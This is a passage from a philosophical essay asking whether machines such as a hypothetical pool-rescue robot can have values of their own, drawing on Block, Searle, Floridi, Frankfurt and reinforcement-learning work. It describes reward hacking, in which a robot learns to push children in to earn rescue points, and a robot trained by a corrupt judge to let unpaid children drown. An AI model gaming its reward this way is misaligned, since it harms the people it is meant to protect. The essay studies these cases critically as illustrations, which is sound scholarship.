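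There is clearly some truth in the idea that the good deeds of a pool robot run by a lookup table are likewise its programmers' deeds. According to *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (2015), a mousetrap deserves neither praise nor blame because it follows rules that humans supplied in full, and those humans hold all the responsibility for what it does. The lookup table is like a mousetrap with 10²⁰ triggers. The robot goes left when the child is on the left because a programmer once decided that it should.

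However, a rescue differs somewhat from a pun, which is finished once someone has thought of it, so that the machine only has to repeat it. The programmer who wrote "reach left" was sitting at a desk, possibly years earlier, when no child was in danger. Block contrasts the conversation machine with a two-way radio, which also produces sensible replies, but only because the person at the other end hears the questions. An engineer who steered the pool robot by radio would see and save this particular child. The programmers who wrote the table never find out that there is a child. They deserve credit for making a good decision in advance, like someone who hangs a life ring beside a pool, but it would be odd to say that they carried out the rescue.

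The programmers may not have had good values, either. Perhaps the company paid them by the entry and they gave no thought to what the entries were for. Perhaps it split the work so finely that none of them knew the numbers had anything to do with children. The robot would still save just as many lives and deserve no more praise than before. So the reason it deserves no credit can't be that the programmers deserve it instead.

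Block similarly argues in a footnote that the conversation machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by cosmic accident, without any programmers. It is unintelligent because it does nothing except look things up. The programmers' work explains only why its replies seem clever.

This matters for the second premise of the playback argument, which says that the values behind a machine's actions belong to somebody else. If a pool robot came together by accident, nobody else's values would be behind its actions, but we still wouldn't think it had values of its own. So the objection to the table is that it has no values, rather than that someone else's values are behind it. Showing that a robot's standards came from its makers doesn't by itself show that the robot has no standards of its own.

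Some philosophers would reject this way of judging the table. Mark Coeckelbergh, for example, holds that what matters morally about non-humans is their performance, not their intentional states, and that we are justified in ascribing "virtual" moral agency to them to the extent that they appear similar to us. By that standard, a table-driven robot that looked and acted just like a lifeguard would qualify as well as any non-human could. But a person could accept both this view and the playback argument, because the view is about how we may treat machines given how they appear to us, and the argument is about whether the robot has earned any praise.

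Another objection is that Block is wrong about what the example shows. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the conversation machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If something similar were true at the pool, the robot's defect would have to appear in what it does, and one obvious place is step 21, where the table runs out. Block replies to worries about time limits that people have them too, since nobody could keep up a conversation for five hundred years. This seems right, because adding ten steps would make the table ten billion times longer without making the robot care about the child.

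### The Chinese room

The lookup table is an unusual kind of machine, but John Searle's Chinese room argument is meant to cover every computer program. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) was responding to claims about a program that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man is served a burned hamburger and storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate it, the program would answer no, although the story doesn't say. Some researchers took this to show that the program understood the story.

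Searle imagines himself in a room, matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass him batches of symbols that they call a script, a story and some questions, and they call the symbols he passes back answers. Searle knows none of this. He also gets stories and questions in English. His answers in the two languages are equally good, but in English he knows that he is reading about hamburgers. In Chinese he has everything a computer gets from its program, yet he understands nothing. He concludes that running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

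By Searle's argument, the pool robot is no better off for having a camera and an arm. He imagines himself inside a robot, where some of the symbols he receives come from its camera and some of those he sends out move its limbs. He doesn't know this and follows the rules as before. At the pool, he would match one symbol with another, and the robot's arm would lift a child from the water. He wouldn't know that he had rescued anyone, so he would be astonished if the parents thanked him, and Searle would add that there is no one else in the robot for them to thank.

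Searle's more general point is that simulating something is not the same as producing it. For example, a computer model of a flood doesn't wet the floor. But the pool robot doesn't simulate a rescue, because it really does get the child out of the water. If anything is only simulated, it is the lifeguard's understanding of the danger or his concern for the child. The film is almost the opposite, because it shows a man who did care, but no rescue is happening when the film plays.

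Functionalists reply that some things, unlike floods, can be produced by simulating them. A computer that simulates adding up a bill has added up the bill. If understanding and valuing depend on how a system's internal states are related to each other, to what it detects and to what it does, then a complete enough simulation of them would be real understanding and valuing. Functionalists would say that the man in Searle's room is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese.

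Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, perhaps outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. This reply is less conclusive than it looks, because it assumes that if something inside the man understood Chinese, he would too, and a functionalist would deny that. But Searle is right that functionalists can't establish that the system understands just by pointing to its good answers, since whether good answers are enough for understanding is what's in dispute.

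In *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (1986), LaChat gives a functionalist reply to the common complaint that a computer can never be moral because it lacks free will and only does what someone has programmed it to do. He argues that thought depends on the machinery of the brain, and that a chip whose parts were related in the same way could in principle do the same job. If people do have free will, he sees no reason why it couldn't emerge in a sufficiently complex machine, as it may emerge in a growing child. He thinks that those who rule this out altogether usually assume that the mind is separate from the brain, an assumption for which he finds no evidence. His argument challenges the view that no machine could have values, but it doesn't show that any actual machine has them.

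Searle says that machines can obviously think, because our brains are machines, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think too. He denies only that a program could ever be enough for thought. So even if the Chinese room argument succeeds, it doesn't support the strong reading of the playback argument, on which every possible machine is like the video player.

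### Recordings and programs that compute

The main objection to the analogy is that a program that computes its response differs in kind from a recording, so what is true of a video player may not be true of the program. The pool robot estimates where the child is and works out a clear path. One short rule, to take the shortest safe route to the child, replaces the whole table. Its programmers never thought about most of the 10²⁰ histories, so if the child is a metre to the left, nobody has already decided what the robot should do.

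Block would agree that this difference is important. One objection to the conversation machine argument is that it would imply that every machine's intelligence belongs to its programmers. Block replies that if we ever make an intelligent machine, we will probably do it by giving it general ways of learning and solving problems, and the intelligence it shows will be its own, just as ours is our own even if our parents worked hard to produce it. The lookup table lacks the "richness" that intelligence requires. Block admits to being unable to say exactly what this richness is, so it is hard to tell how much a pool robot would need.

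Defenders of the playback argument can accept all of this and say that the recording was only supposed to show that matching behaviour is not enough for moral agency. A forged banknote may look exactly like a real one, so we can't tell that a note is real just from its appearance, but that doesn't mean the note in your pocket is a forgery. Similarly, the replay robot shows that a machine can do what a good person would do on one occasion without being a moral agent, and the table shows that this is possible even for a machine that would do the right thing on *every* occasion. Neither shows that the pool robot isn't a moral agent. To argue that, a defender has to look at how the robot produces its behaviour.

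This answer is correct, but it weakens the argument considerably. The second premise is that a machine which reproduces moral actions is like the player, and the player example no longer supports that premise. The example is only a reason not to infer from the robot's good behavior that it has values.

Defenders may be able to restore part of their case with another of Block's examples. In it, a computer stores the position and velocity of every particle in your body, calculates how they would all move, and makes a robot do whatever you would have done. It computes a huge amount and needs no table. But Block thinks that when you are doing philosophy, the machine is calculating the paths of particles to imitate you, not doing philosophy itself. Block says only that the machine is *arguably* unintelligent, and admits that the case for this is incomplete.

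A pool robot could work similarly, by predicting what a particular excellent lifeguard would do and then doing it. It would go left when the child was on the left because he would have gone left. This robot responds to circumstances and computes every movement, but it still seems to be playing back someone else's goodness. A functionalist might reply that a detailed enough prediction would include whatever makes the lifeguard care. That may be true of a simulation of his whole brain, but it is much less plausible if the robot uses a few statistics about where lifeguards tend to swim.

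So computing its responses doesn't by itself show that a machine has values. Block's reply about parents also doesn't address a difference between intelligence and values. Intelligence is largely a matter of working out what to do, so if a machine works things out, it is reasonable to call the intelligence its own. Values are about what is worth doing. The pool robot works out its own route, but its makers decided that it should go to the child. Someone who thinks the robot has its own values has to explain how that decision could become the robot's, perhaps through feedback about the results of its actions.

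## Does a machine that responds to feedback escape the argument?

Feedback is information about the effects or quality of an action that changes what a system does next. A film gets none, and neither does the replay robot, which continues its motions even when its gripper closes on water. The pool robot gets a lot of it. Someone who thinks the pool robot has values of its own will point to this, and a defender of the playback argument will answer that a thermostat gets feedback too. Both points may be valid, because "responding to feedback" covers at least four different abilities.

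### Four kinds of responsiveness

Steering by sensors is the simplest kind of feedback. As the robot rolls towards the child, its camera detects that she has drifted half a metre to the right, and the robot turns. Unlike a recording, the robot responds to its circumstances and has a goal in the sense that a thermostat has one. But the feedback only concerns how far the gripper is from the child, and nothing the camera detects could change whether the robot tries to close that gap.

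Learning from reward or correction changes more. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a score after each one, and gradually shifts towards those that score highest. Suppose the makers let the robot practise on dummies and give it a point whenever a dummy reaches the tiles. After thousands of attempts, it may lift in a way none of them thought of, so they haven't decided its movements in advance, as they would have if they had written a lookup table. *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?* (DeBaets, 2014) distinguishes simple learning, in which a machine gets better at following its existing rules, from more complex learning, in which it rewrites them. DeBaets thinks the second would look something like the beginnings of virtue, although she also requires empathy and a built-in orientation towards the good.

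However, learning to earn points isn't quite the same as learning to rescue. Badea and Artus argue in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) that any rule or goal can be interpreted in ways that the people who wrote it would reject. A robot that earns a point for every child it lifts out of the water could earn more by nudging children in first. If its makers deducted points for nudging, it might learn to leave the tiles wet so that children slip in.

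The third ability is changing course when given a reason. Suppose a mother shouts that her son is only practising holding his breath, and the robot turns back. Her remark corrects a factual mistake but doesn't change the robot's standards for when to attempt a rescue. A reason can also change the standards themselves. Suppose a lifeguard points out that the robot has been ignoring elderly swimmers, who can drown too, and it watches them from then on. The robot now counts something as a reason for a rescue that it didn't count before.

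The fourth is weighing a correction and sometimes rejecting it. The manager tells the robot to stop rescuing children whose parents haven't paid. The robot checks this against its other standards, finds that an unpaid bill has no bearing on whether to rescue a child, and continues to rescue everyone. Its refusal matters because it accepts the lifeguard's correction and rejects the manager's based on the difference between them. Refusal alone would not be impressive, since a film also stays the same whatever correction it is given.

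### Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability

The best-known case for counting adaptive machines as moral agents comes from Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. They give three criteria for being an agent:

- *Interactivity*: the system and its surroundings can act on each other.
- *Autonomy*: the system can change its state without an outside stimulus.
- *Adaptability*: the system's interactions can change the rules by which it moves from one state to another.

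On their account, an agent is a *moral* agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They ask us to imagine two agents in a hospital, H and W, when all we can observe is how they meet these criteria. Both take in information about a patient, make flexible decisions and revise their procedures in the light of earlier treatments. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is human and the other is artificial, but we can't tell which from what we can observe. Floridi and Sanders conclude that both are moral agents.

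They think we can only ask whether something is an agent relative to a "level of abstraction", which is a set of features we choose to observe. They illustrate this with Menace, a machine that Donald Michie made out of matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. It has a matchbox for each of about 300 positions, containing coloured beads for the possible moves, and it moves by drawing a bead at random. If Menace loses, its operator removes a bead for each move it made. The operator adds one bead per move after a draw and three after a win. Someone who watches a single game sees no adaptation. Over a tournament, Menace visibly improves until it never loses, so at that level it is an agent. It isn't an agent at the level of someone who can see inside the boxes, because there it follows a fixed procedure for adding and removing beads.

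The same would be true of a pool robot that learns. Regular swimmers would see it adapt over the summer, while an engineer with the code would see a fixed procedure for updating numbers. Floridi and Sanders say that the swimmers' level of description suits commercial software, whose users can't read the code, and the engineer's suits open-source software. This seems to imply that the robot could stop being a moral agent when its manufacturer published the code. They deny that the choice of level is arbitrary, because some levels serve a given purpose better than others. That answer is reasonable if we are choosing a useful description of the robot, but less helpful if we want to know whether the robot deserves thanks, which surely doesn't depend on who has read the code.

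*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses levels of abstraction to argue against Floridi and Sanders. It argues that, at the designer's level, a machine that runs on a table nobody can modify is not a moral agent, and the designer is fully responsible for what it does. The objection is strengthened by the fact that a lookup table can imitate learning. The table's writers could include in each history the points the robot has received, and list the movement that a learning robot with that history would make next. The swimmers would see the robot improve all summer, although nothing inside it had changed. A large enough recording can therefore meet all three criteria at the swimmers' level. A real robot that seems to learn almost certainly does learn, but the example shows that adaptability counts against the playback argument only if it is a fact about how the robot works.

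The word "autonomy" also suggests more than the criterion requires. A wall clock meets the criterion because it changes its state without any outside stimulus. Bertolini and Episcopo (2022), in *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?*, warn that engineers and lawyers may use the word for different qualities than philosophers do. They add that on the standard conception of action, a system acts only if it brings something about intentionally, which none of the three criteria requires.

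Floridi and Sanders accept that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame an artificial agent. They compare it to a search-and-rescue dog, which is the source of a good deed and plays a main part in a moral situation without being responsible for what it does. This removes most of the conflict with the playback argument, which uses "moral agent" for beings that can deserve praise or blame. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* goes further and asks whether even the conditions for accountability presuppose consciousness. Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2024), in *Minimum levels of interpretability for artificial moral agents*, are willing to call machines "true" moral agents if they meet the three criteria to some degree, but they leave aside who is responsible for a machine's decisions. If we only need a word for things that make a moral difference, we can use Brey's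 "moral factor", which doesn't suggest that they are agents.

One detail of Floridi and Sanders's account helps the defender. They call an agent morally good if all its actions respect a certain threshold. For the pool robot, the threshold might be that no child stays underwater for more than 20 seconds. They say that for artificial agents, people use their own ethical judgement to decide how much to tolerate. So however much the robot adapts to stay within the limit, it is still following a limit that people set.

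### Frankfurt's cases

People often say that a machine deserves no credit because it couldn't have done anything else. If that were a good reason, feedback would be irrelevant, since a robot that learns has no more choice about the result than one that doesn't. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), Harry Frankfurt argued against the underlying assumption that someone is morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise.

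Frankfurt first imagines that Jones has decided to do something, and that someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If the threat has no effect on Jones and he acts on his earlier decision, we hold him responsible as usual. To meet the objection that Jones could still have defied the threat, Frankfurt adds a man called Black, who wants Jones to do a certain thing but would rather not interfere. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Black saw that Jones was going to decide against it, he would make Jones do it, perhaps with a potion or by manipulating his brain. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black never has to act. Jones couldn't have avoided doing it, but he seems exactly as responsible as he would have been if Black hadn't been there.

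Now suppose the pool robot contains an emergency module that would take over if the main software were about to leave a child in the water. The main software has never failed, so the module has never run. With the module, the robot can't let a child drown, but this is no reason to give it less credit than an otherwise identical robot without the module. If neither robot deserves credit, the reason must be how the main software works.

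### Fischer and Ravizza on responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza develop this idea in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Jones as a whole person can't respond to reasons for doing otherwise, because Black would stop him. But Black never actually intervenes, so Fischer and Ravizza assess the *mechanism* that produces the action, here Jones's ordinary deliberation. They keep that mechanism the same, leave Black out, and ask what Jones would do if the reasons were different.

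Responsibility can't require the mechanism to act on every sufficient reason, because then nobody who gave in to temptation would be responsible for it. But responding to just one possible reason is not enough. Fischer and Ravizza consider a man who attacks the passengers on a ferry with a sabre, and who would have stopped only if he had noticed one of them smoking a particular kind of pipe. He is too disconnected from reality to be responsible.

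They solve this by splitting the requirement in two. *Receptivity* is the ability to recognise reasons. It must be regular, which means that the reasons the mechanism recognises form a pattern other people can understand, and some of those reasons must be moral. *Reactivity* is the ability to act on the recognised reasons, and it can be much weaker. The mechanism only has to be one that would act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least one possible case. They call the combination moderate reasons-responsiveness. Reactivity has to be the weaker requirement because we blame people when they see what they ought to do and don't do it. Requiring some moral reasons excludes clever animals and very young children, who respond sensibly to food and danger but can't recognise a moral claim.

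A robot that only steers by sensors passes very little of this test. It would go left if the child were on the left, but it would crush a toddler in its way unless someone had programmed it to take toddlers into account. A robot that learned from rewards might do better or worse, depending on what it learned. If all the dummies in training wore red swimming costumes, it might have learned to lift out anything red. It would then rescue most children in red but ignore a drowning child in blue, a pattern that makes about as much sense as the pipe.

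Suppose a robot goes to a drowning child but not to one who is diving, takes a longer route to avoid hitting a swimmer, and leaves a child whom a lifeguard has already reached. If recognising a reason only requires that the right facts change what the robot does in the right way, the robot is receptive to the small range of moral reasons that come up at a pool. If it means accepting that the reason has some claim on you, we can't tell from the robot's behaviour alone. Fischer and Ravizza were writing about people, who normally do both. They also require the mechanism behind an action to be the agent's own, so even a robot that was fully responsive to moral reasons would satisfy only half of their account.

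### The corrupt judge

We can separate responding to feedback from responding to reasons by making the feedback bad. Suppose a judge awards the robot points, and the robot estimates how many points each action will earn. It always takes the action with the highest estimate, then moves that estimate a tenth of the way towards the points it has just received. Rescuing a child has always earned 1 point, so the estimate for rescuing is 1. The estimate for leaving a child in the water is 0.

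The company that runs the pool then changes the judge's instructions. Families who have paid wear wristbands. From now on, the robot loses a point if it rescues a child without a wristband, and gains a point if it leaves one to drown. After *n* more rescues of children without wristbands, its estimate for rescuing them is:

2 × 0.9ⁿ − 1

After six rescues, this value is about 0.06, and the robot still goes in. After seven, it falls below 0, to about −0.04, so the robot leaves the eighth child in the water. It gains a point for doing so, which raises its estimate for leaving such children, and it never goes back to rescuing them.

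The robot has learned exactly what the judge taught it, and the drowning child affected its learning only through the judge's points. In this respect the robot does resemble the video player, which will show a murder as readily as a rescue if someone changes the film.

The makers could prevent this by switching off the robot's learning before they deliver it. The company's points would then have no effect, but neither would any other feedback, including correction from the lifeguard who noticed that the robot was ignoring elderly swimmers.

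Badea and Artus suggest giving machines "relational" goals, such as gaining their trainers' trust, so that the trainers' opinion decides whether the machine has succeeded. This could help with the wet tiles, because trainers who noticed the trick would trust the robot less. But if the managers were the trainers, a robot whose only goal was their trust would leave the eighth child as well.

A moral agent would not always refuse to comply. A lifeguard might accept a bonus for ignoring the children of families who haven't paid. He would still be a moral agent, though a very bad one. We would blame him because he knew that the child was drowning, knew that this was a reason to dive in, and let the money outweigh it. The test is therefore whether the agent weighs a reason against complying. The lifeguard did, but the robot had no such reason to weigh, because the company had changed the standard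 it used to evaluate its options.

### A robot that learns reasons

If the problem is that a number contains no reasons, a natural solution is to include reasons in the feedback. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that learns this way. In a simple grid world, it has to carry a package across a narrow bridge as fast as possible. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown after a while unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent walks into someone on the bridge, it pushes them in.

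Ordinary reinforcement learning takes care of the delivery. In addition, the agent has a list of rules, each of which links a fact to a type of action that the fact is a reason for, and a ranking of some rules above others. Both are empty at the start. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It reads the morally relevant facts about the current situation, such as "someone is drowning".
2. It finds the rules that apply and checks whether any single move is compatible with all of them.
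3. If no move is, the higher-ranked rule wins. If neither rule ranks above the other, the agent picks one at random.
4. It rules out every move that conflicts with the resulting obligations, and the part that learned to deliver packages chooses from what remains.

A "moral judge" watches the agent and reports only when it acts impermissibly. The report states what the agent ought to have done and the fact that was the reason for it. Suppose someone is drowning and someone else is blocking the bridge. The agent has the rules "if someone is on the bridge, wait" and "if someone is drowning, rescue them", but no ranking between them. It happens to pick the first and waits. The judge then reports that it should have attempted a rescue because someone was drowning. The agent would add the rescue rule if it lacked it. Since it already has the rule, it only ranks it above the waiting rule, and next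 time it will go to the rescue.

Rules with a ranking are a clear improvement on points. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) explains that when an agent relies on rewards instead, whether it pushes one person off the bridge to save another depends only on how the expected gains and losses add up. For example, if a rescue earns 10 points and pushing someone in loses 6, the agent will push whenever its chance of completing the rescue is above 60%, even if nobody decided that 60% was the right threshold. With ranked rules, people can see which consideration the agent prioritized and tell it that this was wrong.

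People still supply a good deal by hand. The agent doesn't work out which facts are morally relevant, because the environment labels them, and it doesn't work out which moves would count as the first step of a rescue. Baum and colleagues left testing for later, but for the first implementations they planned to replace the human judge with a module that applied prewritten rules. The agent would then be gradually reconstructing a list of rules that someone had already written.

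Dargasz built the first implementation in a master's thesis at Saarland University, using a rule-based judge of this kind. In initial tests, the agent learned its reasons from the judge's feedback and acted on the obligations that followed from them, although the experiments also revealed limitations. Dargasz proposes calling such agents morally trustworthy, because they are reliably competent and consistently willing to fulfil their obligations, but says that they lack genuine motives in the human sense and describes their willingness as "enforced". This seems right, because the filter removes the delivery from the agent's options, so the agent never has to prefer a rescue to a delivery. Frankfurt's cases don't excuse this, because the filter runs at every step and belongs to the mechanism we are supposed to assess, whereas Black is only a backup.

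Suppose the agent's world contains a label for people who haven't paid, and its judge is corrupt. When the agent leaves its package to save one of these people, the judge reports that it should have stayed where it was, because the person hadn't paid. The agent adds the rule "if they haven't paid, stay put" and ranks it above "if someone is drowning, rescue them". It stops rescuing people who haven't paid after a single report, whereas the points-based robot saved seven more children before it stopped. The agent may also be harder to correct. The procedure that Baum and colleagues published only adds rules and rankings, so if an honest judge later reversed the correction, the agent would rank each rule above the other. They say that future research will address inconsistent feedback.

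None of this refutes them, since they claim that the agent's actions will be justified only if the judge teaches it good reasons. They also distinguish the reasons an agent has from the reasons there really are. After the corrupt report, only the reasons the agent has justify leaving the person to drown. The agent has no way to get from those reasons to the real ones without the judge's help.

### People who were badly raised

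Someone might object that human beings are in the same position. A child whose parents praise him for cruelty and punish him for kindness may well grow up cruel. Susan Wolf describes a case like this in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987). JoJo is the son of a brutal dictator, who gives him a special education and keeps him at his side. JoJo grows up to admire his father and to send people to prison or to their deaths on a whim, and on reflection he wants to be this sort of man. If the pool robot isn't a moral agent because a corrupt judge could make it ignore drowning children, it seems JoJo isn't one either.

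Wolf doubts that JoJo is responsible for what he does, because his upbringing has left him unable to see that it is wrong. If she is right, the objection is much weaker, because we would be treating the man and the machine alike. However, most people with bad upbringings aren't like JoJo.

A child's parents are never his only source of feedback. If they teach him that poor children don't matter, he may still play with one, see her cry when she is hurt, and remember crying over the same thing. He may notice that his parents would be horrified if a lifeguard applied their principle to him. These experiences bear on whether what they taught him is true, and his parents don't control them. Huckleberry Finn's time with Jim led him to act against what he had been taught, though he never worked out an argument against it. So a person can reject a correction without explicitly weighing reasons, as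 long as what moves him is a real reason against it.

The judge is the points-based robot's only source of information about what is worth doing. The robot's camera provides plenty of evidence about children, but none that could show the judge is mistaken, because for the robot "worth doing" just means whatever the judge rewards. Its makers designed it this way, and the same needn't be true of every machine.

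### A machine that could refuse

Suppose the makers have the robot compare each correction with everything it has learned and reject any that doesn't fit. After a thousand lessons in which nobody's bank balance mattered, it would reject the manager's instruction about wristbands.

We can test whether this is the fourth kind of responsiveness by reversing the order of the training. Suppose the corrupt judge trains the robot first, for a thousand lessons, and then an honest lifeguard tells it to rescue the children without wristbands. The robot rejects the lifeguard's correction because it doesn't fit the earlier lessons. Because the check protects whatever the robot learned first and doesn't assess whether a correction is good, it makes the robot harder to corrupt but equally hard to reform.

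A better check would be based on the content of the correction. The robot might reject the rule about wristbands because payment makes no difference to what happens to a child under water, and accept the rule about elderly swimmers because drowning harms them in the same way. It would give the same answers whatever order the lessons came in. Vijayaraghavan and Badea point out that a machine that had only memorised enough examples could pass a test of moral answers, but might not do well on other cases. So we would have to try the robot on corrections unlike any it had met before, such as an instruction to rescue the children of famous people first. The agent that Baum and colleagues describe has no such check, although its rules are in a form that would allow one.

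These differences determine how much each kind of feedback helps against the playback argument. Steering by sensors shows only that the robot isn't replaying a recording, and a sensible defender of the argument never claimed that it was. Learning from rewards shows that the makers didn't choose the robot's movements, but it barely weakens the second premise, because the values behind those movements belong to whoever gives the rewards. A robot that takes in reasons has standards that we can inspect and dispute, and it keeps them when the judge is no longer there, but the last judge still determined what those standards are.

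A robot with the better check is much less like a video player. When it refuses the manager, it isn't carrying out the manager's values. If its makers later took the company's side and it refused them too, its rescues would no longer express what anyone else currently valued. This makes it nearly the opposite of Wolf's android, whose programmer can change its responses from one moment to the next. A defender of the playback argument would have to say that the robot plays back what its makers valued when they built it, since they chose the check as well as the sensors. *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* makes the similar point that people supply the rule by which learning machines learn. If the makers' choice of the check is enough to make the robot's standards somebody else's, the robot could not make them its own however good its judgement at the pool.

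## Can values supplied by designers be a machine's own?

The pool robot's makers chose the check that lets it refuse the manager, so a defender of the playback argument will say that the robot's standards belong to its makers. Parents also decide much of what their children come to care about, yet we don't usually say that a grown woman's kindness belongs to her mother. Whether the robot is different depends partly on what it takes to have a value at all.

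### Three senses of having values

In the least demanding sense, a system has a value if it ranks its options in a certain way and chooses by that ranking. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) defends this sense against the neutrality thesis, the view that values belong to the people who make and use a technology, not to the technology itself. Joseph Pitt, who holds that thesis, says that values guide decisions and that a bridge makes none. Swoboda and Lauwaert reply that artificial agents do make decisions. In their example, an honest person could easily steal an expensive book while the shopkeeper is busy, but ranks leaving without it above stealing it. They think honesty is one of a machine's values if the machine contains a model of morality that produces the same ranking and reliably acts on it. A cash machine doesn't qualify, because nothing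 in it represents honesty.

They support this with results from MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text-based adventure games in which researchers labelled the player's choices for killing, stealing and other kinds of wrongdoing. One agent learned by trial and error to collect as many achievements as it could. A second agent had an added language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) that scored each action for immorality, which made the agent less likely to pick the worst ones. The second agent behaved better than the first in ten of the thirteen categories and worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing.

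So machines can have values in this sense, and those values matter a great deal to the people around them. But this doesn't answer the playback argument. The scoring model learned its ranking from examples that reflected people's moral intuitions, so a defender can agree that the ranking is in the machine and still say that the values are those people's, much as a diary contains its owner's opinions. Swoboda and Lauwaert don't deny this, and they say that such a machine need not be a full ethical agent in Moor's sense. They think the designers' intentions strengthen the case that the machine isn't neutral. But those intentions also make it harder to say that the values are the machine's own, because the more closely the ranking matches what the designers wanted, the easier it is to call it theirs.

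In a second sense, an agent's values are its own only if it endorses them on reflection. Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, or desires about what to desire. *Frankfurt's Theory* recounts his example of a psychologist who treats addicts and would like to feel a craving for the drug to understand them, but doesn't want the craving to make her take it. If she did want that, she would have what Frankfurt calls a second-order *volition*, a desire that a particular desire move her to act.

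Frankfurt thinks that only beings with second-order volitions are persons. An unwilling addict has such volitions because he wants to act on his desire to stay clean, even when he takes the drug instead. A "wanton" may be very clever about getting what he wants, but he has no second-order volitions because he doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

The pool robot seems to be a wanton, because it ranks rescues highest but doesn't evaluate whether it should. Its makers could add a second module that scores the robot's possible rankings, giving higher scores to those based on danger to the child, and corrects the first ranking whenever a corrupt judge's points distort it. This would work rather like a second-order volition. But the makers would have chosen the second ranking too, and adding a third that approved of the second would raise the same question.

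The same problem arises for people. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order volitions are just more desires, so it is unclear why they should be any more a person's own than his other desires. Frankfurt held the same year that if someone identifies with what moves him to act, it is irrelevant what caused him to identify with it. On that view, a robot that really identified with its concern for children would own that concern, even if engineers had produced both the concern and the identification.

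People who find this hard to accept usually want a third condition, a suitable history. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä notice that arguments against machine agency often pick out some ability that robots lack, and roboticists then promise to build it. So Hakli and Mäkelä grant the robot all such abilities, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to keep only those values that it thinks reasons support. They say that the robot might still not be responsible for what it does, because it matters how it came to have these abilities and values.

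They rely on an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is an exceptionally hard-working philosopher who came to value her work in the usual way. Her colleague Beth is less devoted, so their dean has brainwashers secretly give Beth values just like Ann's. Beth wakes up full of enthusiasm for her work, and on reflection she fully endorses that enthusiasm. But we hesitate to say it is her own in the way Ann's is.

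If a robot could endorse its values on reflection, a defender of the video-playback argument who still called it a video player would have to appeal to its history. The defender would then need to explain what kind of history makes values one's own, in a way that excludes every robot without excluding Ann.

### Tracing the suppliers

In *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, Patrick Hew offers the most precise account of this kind. It treats any system as something that follows rules, and it works like this:

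1. List everything that supplied the system with its rules.
2. For each of these suppliers, list everything that supplied *it* with its rules. Keep going, so that a set of chains leads back from the system.
3. See where the chains end. If every one of them reaches, after finitely many steps, a human being who is external to the systems in that chain, the original system is not a moral agent.

A system avoids this verdict if at least one chain never reaches such a person. Avoiding it wouldn't prove that the system is a moral agent, since the criterion can only rule systems out.

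A mousetrap follows the rule that its bar comes down when the pressure on its trigger passes a certain point. The people who designed, made and set the mousetrap supplied this rule. Every chain tracing the rule to its source therefore ends outside the mousetrap after one step, so the mousetrap isn't a moral agent.

The robot that learned from a judge's points chooses its actions using estimates that nobody wrote. Those estimates came from the judge, who awarded the points, and from the program that updated them. The judge is an external human. The program isn't human, but a programmer wrote it and it hasn't changed since. Both sources therefore trace back to humans outside the robot, so the robot isn't a moral agent either.

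Hew reaches the same conclusion about programs that modify their own code and about evolutionary computing, in which candidate solutions compete and the best ones produce the next generation. In each, the part that makes the changes remains as a programmer left it.

A person's responsibility also doesn't shrink as the chain gets longer, even if the machine they built builds another machine, and so on for a million generations. Hew asks us to suppose that the last machine in the series is a mousetrap. It would be exactly like any other mousetrap, and it would be very odd if its makers could escape responsibility for it just by adding steps. This seems right, though it is less obvious when the last machine is something that nobody at the start could have imagined.

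For a machine's rules not to trace back to a programmer, its programs would need to supply one another's rules in a loop. If program A supplied the rules of program B, and B rewrote the rules of A, we could trace the rules from B to A to B forever without reaching a programmer. Hew thinks this is possible in principle but beyond any foreseeable technology. A neural network might do it if its units set the rules for one another, but not if people had fixed the units' settings by training the network.

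A loop like this needn't be impressive, however. Imagine an electronic mousetrap with two short programs that make random changes to each other every night, until none of the programmer's original code remains. Most such traps would soon stop working, but suppose one still catches mice. It has a loop, so the criterion no longer rules it out, yet we still wouldn't blame it for killing a mouse. Hew can accept this, because escaping the criterion was never supposed to be enough for moral agency. But it means that a machine can outgrow what its makers supplied without acquiring values of its own.

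### Does an adult pass the same test?

An adult gets most of her beliefs about right and wrong from parents, teachers and friends, who are all human and external to her. If they were her only sources, every chain tracing a belief back to its source would end in one step, and she would be no more a moral agent than the mousetrap.

Hew replies that an adult in her right mind helps supply her own rules. A chain of suppliers therefore leads from her back to herself without reaching anyone else, so the criterion doesn't rule her out.

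But we wanted to know what she does with her values that the robot doesn't do with its own. To say that she supplies her own rules is to assert a difference without explaining it. Hew says this because the criterion ought to agree with the ordinary view that adults are moral agents. That is a sensible requirement for a criterion, but it begs the question if we are asking whether people and machines differ in this respect.

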